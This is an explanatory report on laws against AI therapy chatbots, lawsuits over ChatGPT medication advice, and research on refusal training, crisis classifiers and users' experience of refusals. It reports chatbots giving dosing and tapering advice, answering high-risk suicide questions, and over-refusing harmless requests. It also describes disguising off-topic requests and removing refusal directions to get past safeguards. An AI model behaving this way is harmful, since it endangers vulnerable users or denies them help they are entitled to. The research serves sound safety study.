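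How hard a ban is to comply with therefore depends on what it restricts. If a state only prohibits claiming that a chatbot is a therapist, a company can comply by changing its marketing and making a few changes to how the model describes itself, and users lose almost no help. If the state prohibits providing therapy, the company has to separate treatment from ordinary conversation by judging the purpose of each exchange. A ban on discussing distress would remove the need for that judgement, but it would also prevent the model from helping an office worker who dreads Mondays and wants advice about a boss.

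### Blocked apps and new labels

Companies that made support apps had the most reason to react. Slingshot AI stopped offering its app, Ash, in Illinois. In a message shown to people there who downloaded it, the company urged them to email their legislators and complained that the law had banned Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The website for Earkick, another support app, had advertised an empathetic AI counsellor, but in September 2025 it described a chatbot for self-care.

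Slingshot's emotional support app left Illinois, while ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that many people use for the same purpose, stayed available and continued to answer people in distress. Slingshot had an obvious interest in complaining about this, but it described what happened fairly.

No state seems to have announced a fine under any of these laws by early December 2026. Without a ruling or a penalty, OpenAI can't know whether Illinois considers ChatGPT's replies therapy.

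Technology companies have also tried to get legislatures to write chatbot safety rules that would exempt some of their key products, McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*. An exemption for general-purpose assistants in a therapy law would settle the uncertainty in these companies' favour, and the law would then cover mostly small companies like Slingshot and Earkick.

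### Suing over advice

Private lawsuits may produce a ruling before regulators do. In October 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* described a suit against OpenAI by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man. He alleges that he was in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He argues that this advice broke California law.

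California has long made it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a licence, even if the person never claims to be a doctor. If a court applied the same principle to a chatbot, describing ChatGPT as a general assistant would not help OpenAI, and the failure of SB 903 would not matter.

Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. A July 2026 suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California court after she died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

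OpenAI could argue that only a person can practise medicine, or that ChatGPT only supplied information, as a book does, and the users made their own decisions. The comparison with a book is weaker when the chatbot works out a dose for a particular patient.

These plaintiffs also have a much stronger claim of unlicensed practice than most users who got bad emotional support from ChatGPT would have. The law reserves choosing a drug and setting its dose for prescribers, but friends can comfort someone after a divorce without a licence. If the plaintiffs won, OpenAI's most obvious response would be to stop ChatGPT giving personal advice about medication, which would be a far narrower restriction than ending emotional support and easier to define.

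### Wellness or care

Supporters of the bans worry about deception and bad care. Bob Morgan, who introduced the Illinois bill, spoke of "horror stories" in which AI pretends to be a licensed therapist and pushes people in crisis towards dangerous behaviour (quoted in Capitol Fax, *It's a law*, 2025). Two consumer groups, PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America, argued for restriction in a joint report in January 2026.

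The argument about care is a stronger reason for a ban than the argument about deception, which Utah's disclosure rule should be enough to address because it makes chatbots tell users they are AI. A therapist has years of training and can lose their licence for harming a client. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and disclosing that it is an AI doesn't improve its advice.

Critics object that a company can evade the bans by calling its product self-care and adding a disclaimer that it is not therapy. Earkick's new description suggests how easy this is. The objection is most convincing against a law like Tennessee's, which restricts only what a company claims. In Illinois, a new label should not be enough by itself, because a service that aims to improve someone's mental health counts as therapy whatever it is called. But a company that avoids the word "therapy" has a better chance of qualifying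 for the state's self-help exemption.

A proposal from Stanford would create a separate designation for therapy products. That could give companies a reason to stop using euphemisms, if designated products that succeeded in clinical tests could be advertised openly as therapy. It would have less effect on ChatGPT, because OpenAI could choose never to seek the designation. Regulators would then have to decide what an undesignated chatbot may not do, which would again require a definition of therapy.

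Joe Braidwood, who co-founded the AI support app Yara, closed it in November 2025 because he could not draw the same boundary between wellness and care. He thought AI could help with everyday stress, poor sleep or a difficult conversation, but that it became dangerous when someone in crisis or with deep trauma turned to it. An app can't easily serve one group and exclude the other, because a person may belong to both. Someone who has asked for help with sleep all week may then say they want to die. Braidwood could end the risk by closing Yara because support was all it offered, but OpenAI could not close ChatGPT without also ending unrelated uses, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

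## Training a model to refuse: evidence from mental health conversations

If Illinois decided that ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were therapy, OpenAI could train the model to stop giving them. No lab seems to have trained a general-purpose model to refuse all requests for emotional support, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from refusal training on other subjects and from how models trained to refuse dangerous requests respond to people who say they are suicidal.

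### How refusal training works

A developer collects requests that the model should decline and pairs each with a refusal, such as an apology and a sentence of explanation. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model becomes more likely to produce the refusal when it gets that request. Developers usually mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers, because a model that sees only refusals may learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as:

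total error = α × (error on refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on helpful answers)

The error is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the refusals count.

Another method scores replies that the model itself writes. The score can come from a fixed rule that checks whether a reply is harmful, or from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Safe completion also uses this method.

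With either method, the model can do well in training without learning the developer's definition of the forbidden subject. It only has to learn a pattern that predicts which requests call for a refusal, and a wrong pattern may fit the training examples as well as the developer's definition does.

### Learning the wrong pattern

Suppose the training data include a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. The fakery makes the request harmful, but training also links refusal to its harmless wording, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call such wording a refusal trigger.

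The researchers tested this by removing the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before refusal training, a version of Meta's Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and with helpful answers mixed in (α = 0.2), it refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% when they reworded the requests to resemble the originals less.

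The choice of harmless training examples mattered more than their number. The model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems after training with about 22,000 general examples, but only 1% after training with 248 examples built from the refused requests. However, it also let through more harmful requests, 8% instead of 1% on one test. These were small models, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the exact rates may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

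*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusals during the training of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The probability of refusing an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages. The model represents toxic prompts and harmless ones that look toxic in similar ways, so each adjustment that makes it refuse toxic prompts also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

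*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that stock opening phrases in refusals make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the phrases themselves don't decline anything. Training the model on the reasons for a refusal instead of stock phrases reduces the problem.

A lab that trained a model to decline emotional support would run into the same difficulty. If the examples included "My mother died and I can't stop crying", the model might also decline "My mother died and I need to cancel her phone contract".

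### Refusal as a direction

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding this direction to the activations while the model is running tends to make the model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply.

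Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, built such a direction from general harmful requests, leaving out everything about suicide and self-harm. They gave the models social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The direction predicted fairly well which posts two of the models would refuse to engage with. Removing it from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, cut explicit refusals from 20–31% to under 1%, in samples the researchers had chosen to contain many refusals.

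So when someone writes that they want to die, these models may refuse through the same mechanism as when someone asks how to build a weapon. Goel and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models interpret the post as a harmful request. But it suggests that a lab can produce a model that refuses people in distress without training it to.

A lab might hope to find a separate refusal direction for each subject and strengthen only one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, questions with missing information and requests for professional advice. The directions differed, with a similarity typically between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

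But strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. At high strength, the professional-advice direction made Google's Gemma 2 refuse all 200 prompts in a test where half were harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether it emphasized that the model was not human or that the request was illegal. The three models don't seem to contain a narrow refusal that can simply be strengthened. But they were small, and adding a direction is much cruder than retraining, so a narrow refusal may still be possible.

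### Training a narrow refusal

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for the target requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, from 2% to 74%. XSTest is not about politics, so the model had become much more likely to refuse requests outside the intended subject.

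In a separate comparison, the researchers got a much better result by adding paired examples. For each harmful request, they generated a paraphrase that the model should refuse and a harmless request on the same topic that it should answer. On 1,539 new pairs, wrongful refusals of the harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals of the harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%.

I think this is the best evidence that refusal training can be made narrow. However, the model still answers about one in eight of the requests it is meant to refuse when nobody has tried especially hard to get around the refusal.

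A lab could write similar pairs for emotional support. "Act as my therapist" would be paired with "Explain how therapists treat depression, for my psychology essay". But the people writing the pairs would also have to decide whether the model should refuse the worker who can't sleep, and make thousands of similar decisions. The model can't learn which requests to refuse more precisely than those people can define them.

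### Refusals in current models

Commercial models now rarely fail the older tests of over-refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran ten public test sets on six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models did well on the older sets of safe prompts, but across all the prompts that were not openly harmful, they refused in about 4,500 of roughly 42,000 attempts. Some of those prompts were controversial and not clearly safe, so not every refusal was a mistake. The count includes only the models' own refusals, because Jordan recorded blocks by providers' classifiers separately. A lab that reported only its scores on the older tests could make over-refusal look almost solved.

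Jordan also took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases. Current models therefore seem to distinguish explaining a subject from providing something a person could act on. That boundary is sensible for weapons, but it would not do much to block emotional support, because an explanation of grief can itself be comforting.

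Current models rarely refuse in conversations about mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 invented mental health conversations, and 18 of the models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication or requests written as if by a clinician. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all related to neurodegeneration, such as Alzheimer's disease. The refusals were empty replies with a refusal code, so a filter separate from the model may have produced some of them.

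These few refusals were mainly in response to technical questions rather than to people looking for comfort. But only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, so the test gives little information about crises.

### Replies to people at risk of suicide

A 2025 study led by the research organisation RAND tested more directly how chatbots respond to crisis questions. Clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times (HealthDay, 2025). All three refused to answer the very high-risk questions directly. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones, such as a question about suicide rates by region (Euronews, 2025).

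Gemini was the least likely to answer any question about suicide, even requests for basic statistics. Ryan McBain, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that Google might have "gone overboard". ChatGPT had the opposite problem, directly answering 78% of the high-risk questions, according to 404 Media. Both ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about how deadly particular methods are. The researchers counted direct answers without rating their quality, and the companies have since replaced these models.

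Goel and colleagues tested eight models on 3,247 posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of them, depending on the dataset, while most of the other models almost never did. Other problems were more common. An AI judge checked replies for 29 faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving wrong information, and flagged 18% to 64% of replies to posts from a Reddit forum on suicide, depending on the model.

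When the models were given labels for the suicide-related themes in a post, they refused less often, but four of the eight gave more faulty replies to the Reddit posts and none improved significantly. A response protocol written with clinicians worked much better. With the protocol and the labels together, only 2% to 3% of replies to those posts had a fault, and refusals fell in the models that had refused most. A model therefore needs guidance on how to respond to a problem as well as an accurate way to detect it.

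A model can also withdraw without refusing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one per message. The participants rated 829 replies.

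The model almost always expressed empathy and urged the client to seek help. But only 14% of its replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and by the seventh message an invitation was about one-sixth as likely as at the start. The study covered one model, and a single person rated each reply. Even so, it found that the model withdrew in a way that counting refusals would mostly miss.

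*IatroBench* (2026) scores such omissions separately from bad advice. One example concerns benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that can be dangerous to stop suddenly. A safety-trained model might withhold a schedule for reducing the dose, but its safety training should not stop it from warning the user against quitting abruptly. A lab that withdrew mental health advice could defend withholding the schedule. But if the model also omitted the warning, someone could be badly hurt, and a test that counted only harmful statements would record no failure.

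### Keeping an assistant to one job

A lab or business can write the restriction into a system prompt instead of retraining the model. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. It set up 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for bank customers and one for medical appointments, each with a prompt listing what it could and could not do. Each assistant got 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects.

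The researchers then reworded the exam questions to look as if they belonged to the assistant's job. For example, a user might wrap a chemistry question in a story about a bank customer. These are the results in English for some of the larger models:

| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
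| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Most of these models refused obvious off-topic questions, but rewording the questions got past several of them. Qwen-3 refused nearly all of the obvious questions but less than a third of the reworded ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 held up well, although the researchers report getting versions of ChatGPT and Claude to answer a forbidden coding question by disguising it further.

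Adding a reminder after the user's message to focus on the system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for reworded off-topic questions from 4% to 85%, with almost no effect on its answers to permitted questions. But the same reminder cut the share of on-topic questions that Gemma 3 answered from 74% to 37%. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, had answered a single disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from almost 100% to 53%.

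Withdrawing a single use would probably be harder than limiting a model to one job. An anatomy question is clearly outside the job of a bank's assistant. But a general-purpose model with one forbidden use has thousands of permitted ones, and a user can disguise a request for comfort as any of them, such as a request for a short story. The newest models may be harder to fool this way than those of 2025, but a model that refused every sad story to block disguised requests would not be very useful to novelists.

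### How refusals feel to users

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support. The researchers counted vague redirections to another topic as refusals.

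They divide the experience into five phases. The first comes before any refusal, when people form expectations of the chatbot. One user had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing about other people's conversations, so he was angry when it would not discuss something.

The second phase is the refusal, which often came from a misunderstanding. When a man remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he aged, the chatbot told him that it couldn't give medical advice, though he hadn't asked for any.

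Some users felt blamed by a blunt refusal, but one preferred it to a gentle deflection because she could at least tell what had happened. Labs may therefore not be able to solve the problem by softening the language.

The fourth phase is the referral. Users with good access to care sometimes found it useful in retrospect. Others thought it patronising, and one avoided the US crisis line 988 because she worried about privacy and police turning up at her door.

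People reacted differently afterwards. One decided the chatbot had been right to stop him. Another understood the reason but still felt that "nobody could help me". A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which she found less deep but at least willing to guide her.

The professionals mostly favoured referral because they thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable for a crisis. In the survey, both groups rated example refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the midpoint. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, which were mostly negative, and the sample was small and self-selected. The interviews are good evidence that refusals can hurt people, but not of how often they do.

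Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose calling this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning psychological harm caused when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotional conversation. They draw on attachment theory and on the ethics of psychotherapy, which treats dropping a client without warning as abandonment. Their direct evidence is one anonymised post on the social network RedNote, and they say the idea still needs empirical testing.

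The harm is plausible, and some of the interviews by Tang and colleagues are consistent with it. But people can feel bad after a refusal without suffering lasting harm, and nobody has yet compared people whose conversations ended abruptly with similar people whose conversations did not.

Ni and Yang suggest that a chatbot should explain its limits early, acknowledge the person's feelings and offer a choice of next steps. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea and found that prompting a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way improved the quality of its refusals by 28% over a generic prompt. Fine-tuning the model to refuse this way made it refuse and refer people almost perfectly, but its replies became less relevant and the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of request. The model seems to have learned a script, which is roughly what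 several of Tang's users complained about.

### The danger of never refusing

A model that never refuses could keep a person in crisis talking to it when they need someone who can act. Allan Brooks, for example, had delusional conversations with ChatGPT for weeks. Goel and colleagues also found that making a model more willing to engage does not make it safer. When they removed the refusal direction from Phi-4-mini, the share of faulty replies to a sample of Reddit posts rose from 45% to 71%, and the model mentioned the risk of suicide less often.

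Judd and colleagues treat an invitation to keep talking as good practice, partly because research in clinics suggests that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. A clinician who asks can also arrange a follow-up or call an ambulance. A chatbot's invitation might help someone open up, or it might delay a call to a friend. None of these studies followed people to find out whether they sought help or hurt themselves.

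A model has good reason to refuse to give out suicide methods, but little reason to refuse to engage with the person who asks. The clinicians' protocol suggests that a model can decline dangerous help and still respond well by acknowledging the person's distress, checking whether they are safe and pointing them to other people.

But a model that follows this protocol is giving emotional support. A lab that switched off emotional support would need an exception for crises. The model would then comfort people who mentioned suicide and turn away people who were only lonely, some of whom might learn to mention suicide to get support.

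## Classifiers that look for mental health crises

A lab that withdrew emotional support except for people in crisis would have to recognise who was in crisis. Several companies already run classifiers that try to do this, and studies of them give some idea of how accurately a lab could sort messages about distress.

### Building a detector

Developers first have to decide what counts as a crisis. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at Sword Health, a health technology company. Psychologists helped the developers define three categories: risk of self-harm, risk of harm to others, and safe. Safe messages include ordinary talk about depression, relationships or stress, and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work".

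Clinicians then label examples. For the MindGuard test set, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages. All three agreed on 94.4% of them, but 96.3% of the messages were safe, so they could have agreed on most by chance. Their agreement was 0.57 on a measure that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A developer can build a classifier by training a small model on labelled examples or by describing the categories in a prompt to a large model. Sword Health trained its own classifier. Real crises are rare, so it generated conversations between two chatbots and had another AI model label them.

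A trained detector usually gives each message a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. When set to catch 90% of the risky messages in the test set, the larger version of MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones, and when set to catch 95%, it wrongly flagged 5.4%. At the same two catch rates, Meta's general-purpose filter Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 6.6% and 8.8%. Only about 42 messages in the set were risky, so these rates are rough.

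The last step is to decide what to do once the classifier flags a message. At Cerebral, an online mental health company, a detector called CMD-1 moves urgent patient messages to the front of the queue for crisis staff, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Claude shows a banner with helplines. A system can also block the message or send it to another model, as Anthropic has done with some biology questions.

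Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather offer support when it isn't needed than miss someone who could use it. Its classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide. Flagging fiction is reasonable when the result is a banner, which a novelist can dismiss and which then stays away for about two hours. If the same classifier controlled a block, the novelist couldn't use the model to work on that chapter.

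### Verily's filter

The most impressive accuracy figures come from *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a filter made by Verily Life Sciences, the health technology company that funded the study. Eight of the nine authors worked for Verily and owned shares in it.

The filter is a large language model with a detailed prompt. It decides whether a message indicates a crisis and, if so, which of eight kinds, including suicide, psychosis, abuse and eating disorders. The researchers used language models to write 1,800 test messages, half of them indicating a crisis, and two clinicians labelled them. The researchers also tested the filter on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, after clinicians had corrected about 7% of the labels. They also ran general-purpose filters from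 OpenAI and NVIDIA on the same messages.

| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

On Verily's own messages, Verily's filter missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms, while OpenAI's missed 523 crises and raised one false alarm. This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI and NVIDIA, whose filters were not designed to find every kind of crisis on Verily's list. OpenAI's filter caught 92% of threats of violence but only 10% of cases of neglect. However, it caught only 68% of messages about suicide, which it is meant to cover. NVIDIA had an advantage on its own dataset because it trained its filter on some of those messages.

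Verily's test was also easy. About 91% of its crisis messages stated the risk directly, as in "I want to kill myself". The harmless messages covered topics like appointments, insurance, lab results and diet. The listed topics did not include grief, loneliness or a bad week at work, so the specificity of 0.992 gives almost no information about how the filter treats people who are sad but not in danger. Its lower specificity on NVIDIA's messages is probably a better guide to harder cases.

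### False alarms per 100,000 messages

Even if Verily's better figures held in real use, many of the flags would be wrong. Suppose 1 message in 100 is a crisis. Out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are crises and 99,000 are not. The filter catches 1,000 × 0.990 = 990 crises and wrongly flags 99,000 × 0.008 = 792 other messages. Its precision is 990 ÷ (990 + 792), or about 56%.

| Crises per 100,000 messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
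|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 990 | 10 | 792 | 56% |
| 150 (15 in 10,000) | 148.5 | 1.5 | 799 | 16% |
| 50 (5 in 10,000) | 49.5 | 0.5 | 800 | 6% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes as crises become rarer, because nearly all the messages in every row are harmless. At 15 crises in 10,000 messages, specificity would have to reach about 0.9985 for half the flags to be right.

The 15 in 10,000 matches OpenAI's suicide estimate for weekly users, and the 5 in 10,000 matches its estimate for messages. The message estimate is closer to the rate for a filter that checks single messages. Verily's filter also looks for other crises, so the true share would be somewhat higher.

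The precision figures are also less certain than they look, since they rest on seven false alarms in 900 harmless messages. The study's margin of error for specificity runs from 0.984 to 0.996, so if 1 message in 100 is a crisis, precision could be anywhere from 38% to 71%. If the filter had the same error rates as it did on NVIDIA's messages, it would raise almost 14,000 false alarms per 100,000 messages, and precision would be about 7%.

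OpenAI's filter would do better on this measure in the first test, with a precision of 81% at 1 crisis in 100, but it would miss 581 of the 1,000 crises. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms where crises are rare, and that people should check the alerts.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Slingshot AI, which withdrew its support app Ash from Illinois, has audited its detector against real use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit. Four of the paper's six authors worked for the company, and a fifth had research funding from it.

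Ash has two safeguards. The first is a classifier in which a fast model flags possible mentions of suicide or self-harm in users' messages and a slower model checks them. If the slower model confirms a mention, the user sees a banner with crisis resources. The second is in the chatbot itself, which Slingshot trained to recommend a crisis line when someone is at risk.

The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. An AI judge read each conversation four times. Psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had not.

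| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |

Slingshot raised the threshold in December because the September one had produced more false alarms than the reviewers could keep up with. The psychologists had found nothing relevant in 231 of the 276 conversations they read.

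The classifier therefore missed 80 confirmed cases. Even if all 456 of its detections were genuine, it caught only 85% of the real cases among the conversations that the judge flagged. That is well below the 99% in Verily's simulated test, although the two systems and their definitions differ.

The chatbot made up for most of this by giving crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases. Unlike the classifier, it could use what a user had said earlier. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't trigger, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered help.

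The three remaining cases involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the chatbot calmed a user who had wanted to cut herself but gave no crisis line. She later left feedback that the urge had gone away. The audit counts this as a failure, which shows that the number of missing crisis lines is a poor measure of whether users got help.

Reviewing only flagged conversations can't reveal cases that both the judge and the classifier missed, so the researchers called the failure rate in the first version of the audit a lower bound. They later had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the AI's verdicts. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

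The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. Its specificity was 99.2%. Its precision was 54.5%, almost exactly the figure calculated for Verily's filter when 1 message in 100 is a crisis. Six cases are too few to establish the judge's sensitivity, but the result suggests a detector can correctly pass 99% of harmless conversations on a real service and still be wrong in nearly half its alarms. Crisis conversations should be more common on Ash, a mental health app, than on ChatGPT.

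Stamatis and colleagues also tested the chatbot without its classifier on RAND's 30 questions about suicide. It directly answered only 5% of the lowest-risk questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, while three GPT-5 models answered all of them. A support app can redirect people who ask for statistics without becoming much less useful, but a general-purpose chatbot that did the same would be failing at one of its ordinary uses.

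### Turning clinicians' rules into checks

Developers usually can't explain why a detector flagged a particular message. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, tried to fix this in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. They were testing their own method, and two clinicians on the team, both doctoral trainees, wrote its rules and labelled the test messages. The paper is still frank about where the method did badly.

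The clinicians settled on four rules for chatbot replies. For example, a reply to someone in crisis must contain the number 988 or 911, and no reply may give a dose for a medication it names. A language model answers 15 factual questions about each exchange, such as whether the user mentions a lethal method, and a text search checks for 988 or 911. Ordinary code then applies the rules to the 16 results, so a developer can trace every decision.

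The researchers compared the rule system with an AI judge that used the same language model and rules but gave its verdict directly. In 81 exchanges, the clinicians' labels implied that no crisis number was missing. The judge falsely flagged a missing number in 23 of these (28.4%), and the rule system did so in 39 (48.1%). Each failed to flag 2 of the 13 exchanges where a number was missing.

The judge could find crisis numbers in replies but didn't apply the rule correctly. In a larger sample of 294 exchanges, 65 replies already contained 988 or 911, yet the judge flagged 55 of them as needing a crisis number. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a crisis resource, it answered yes for 54.

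The rule system produced false alarms partly because it defaults to the more dangerous answer when the language model can't determine a fact. This default had an unexpected effect when the clinicians refined their rules. They narrowed the definition of acute distress so that "I can't take it anymore" would count if it was about someone's life but not about a breakup. The team also rewrote the questions for the language model.

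On the clinicians' labelled messages, the new version raised fewer false alarms but missed more crises. The researchers then tried both versions on 500 harmless health questions that look risky, taken from a test of over-refusal. The old version blocked 30 of them (6.0%) and the new version blocked 80 (16.0%). In 56 cases, the language model could no longer determine whether the user was in acute distress, and the system blocked all of them. Among the other 444, the share blocked fell from 6.5% to 5.4%.

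A lab that narrowed its definition of emotional support to avoid blocking related kinds of help could have the same problem, because a narrower definition requires subtler judgements and a system that blocks whenever it is unsure may block more. Treating undetermined facts as harmless would have cut the blocks to 24, while sending every doubtful case to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500 replies. The clinicians kept the cautious setting. Lyu and colleagues say the system is not ready for users, since it left only 56 replies unchanged.

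### Detecting support instead of crisis

A crisis detector can't simply be reused to detect emotional support. MindGuard was trained to let through talk about depression, relationships and stress, which a lab withdrawing emotional support would want to catch.

Emotional support is much more common than crisis, so a larger share of a detector's flags would be right at the same accuracy. If a support detector were as accurate as Verily's filter in its best test, and 2.9% of conversations were emotional, about 79% of its flags would be right. That accuracy would be hard to reach because support has no clear boundary.

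Agreement seems stronger on whether a crisis is present than on what type of support a conversation offers. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three AI judges checked 3,000 items for signs of a crisis and disagreed on only 6.8% of them. Even so, one judge flagged 16.2% of the items and another flagged 10.7%. For *AROMA* (2026), two people sorted about 100 excerpts of supportive conversation by type of support and agreed on 81% of them. An AI classifier agreed with each person about as often. Comforting support made up about 83% of the material, so much of this agreement could be chance. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a lab that wanted to stop therapy while allowing practical advice would need to distinguish types of support in roughly this way.

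Support also tends to develop over many messages. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied 766 people who donated their chats and completed a depression questionnaire. Those with more symptoms sought support more often and returned to it month after month. The researchers note that such use may look ordinary in any single exchange and show up only across a person's history.

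Reading more of the conversation should help a classifier detect a crisis. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), Kalinich and colleagues gave three assistants the same user messages in different forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they got the messages separately, 50.0% when the messages formed a conversation, and 87.5% when the researchers combined the messages into one prompt.

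A gate could therefore reread the whole conversation after each message, but it might still act late. The detector in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) was better at recognising that a conversation contained risk than at identifying the message where the risk first appeared. A crisis banner can still be useful if it appears two messages late, but a block on support that starts at the tenth message comes after the user has already received nine messages of support, and it ends the conversation just when they have begun to confide.

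No study seems to have measured how well a detector separates emotional support from related kinds of help, though researchers have built classifiers for similar purposes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used 25 classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness and dependence. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) used a vote among three models to decide whether a user was seeking emotional support, based on the first three messages. That is enough for collecting research examples, but a gate built this way would miss users who brought up a problem such as a divorce only later in the conversation.

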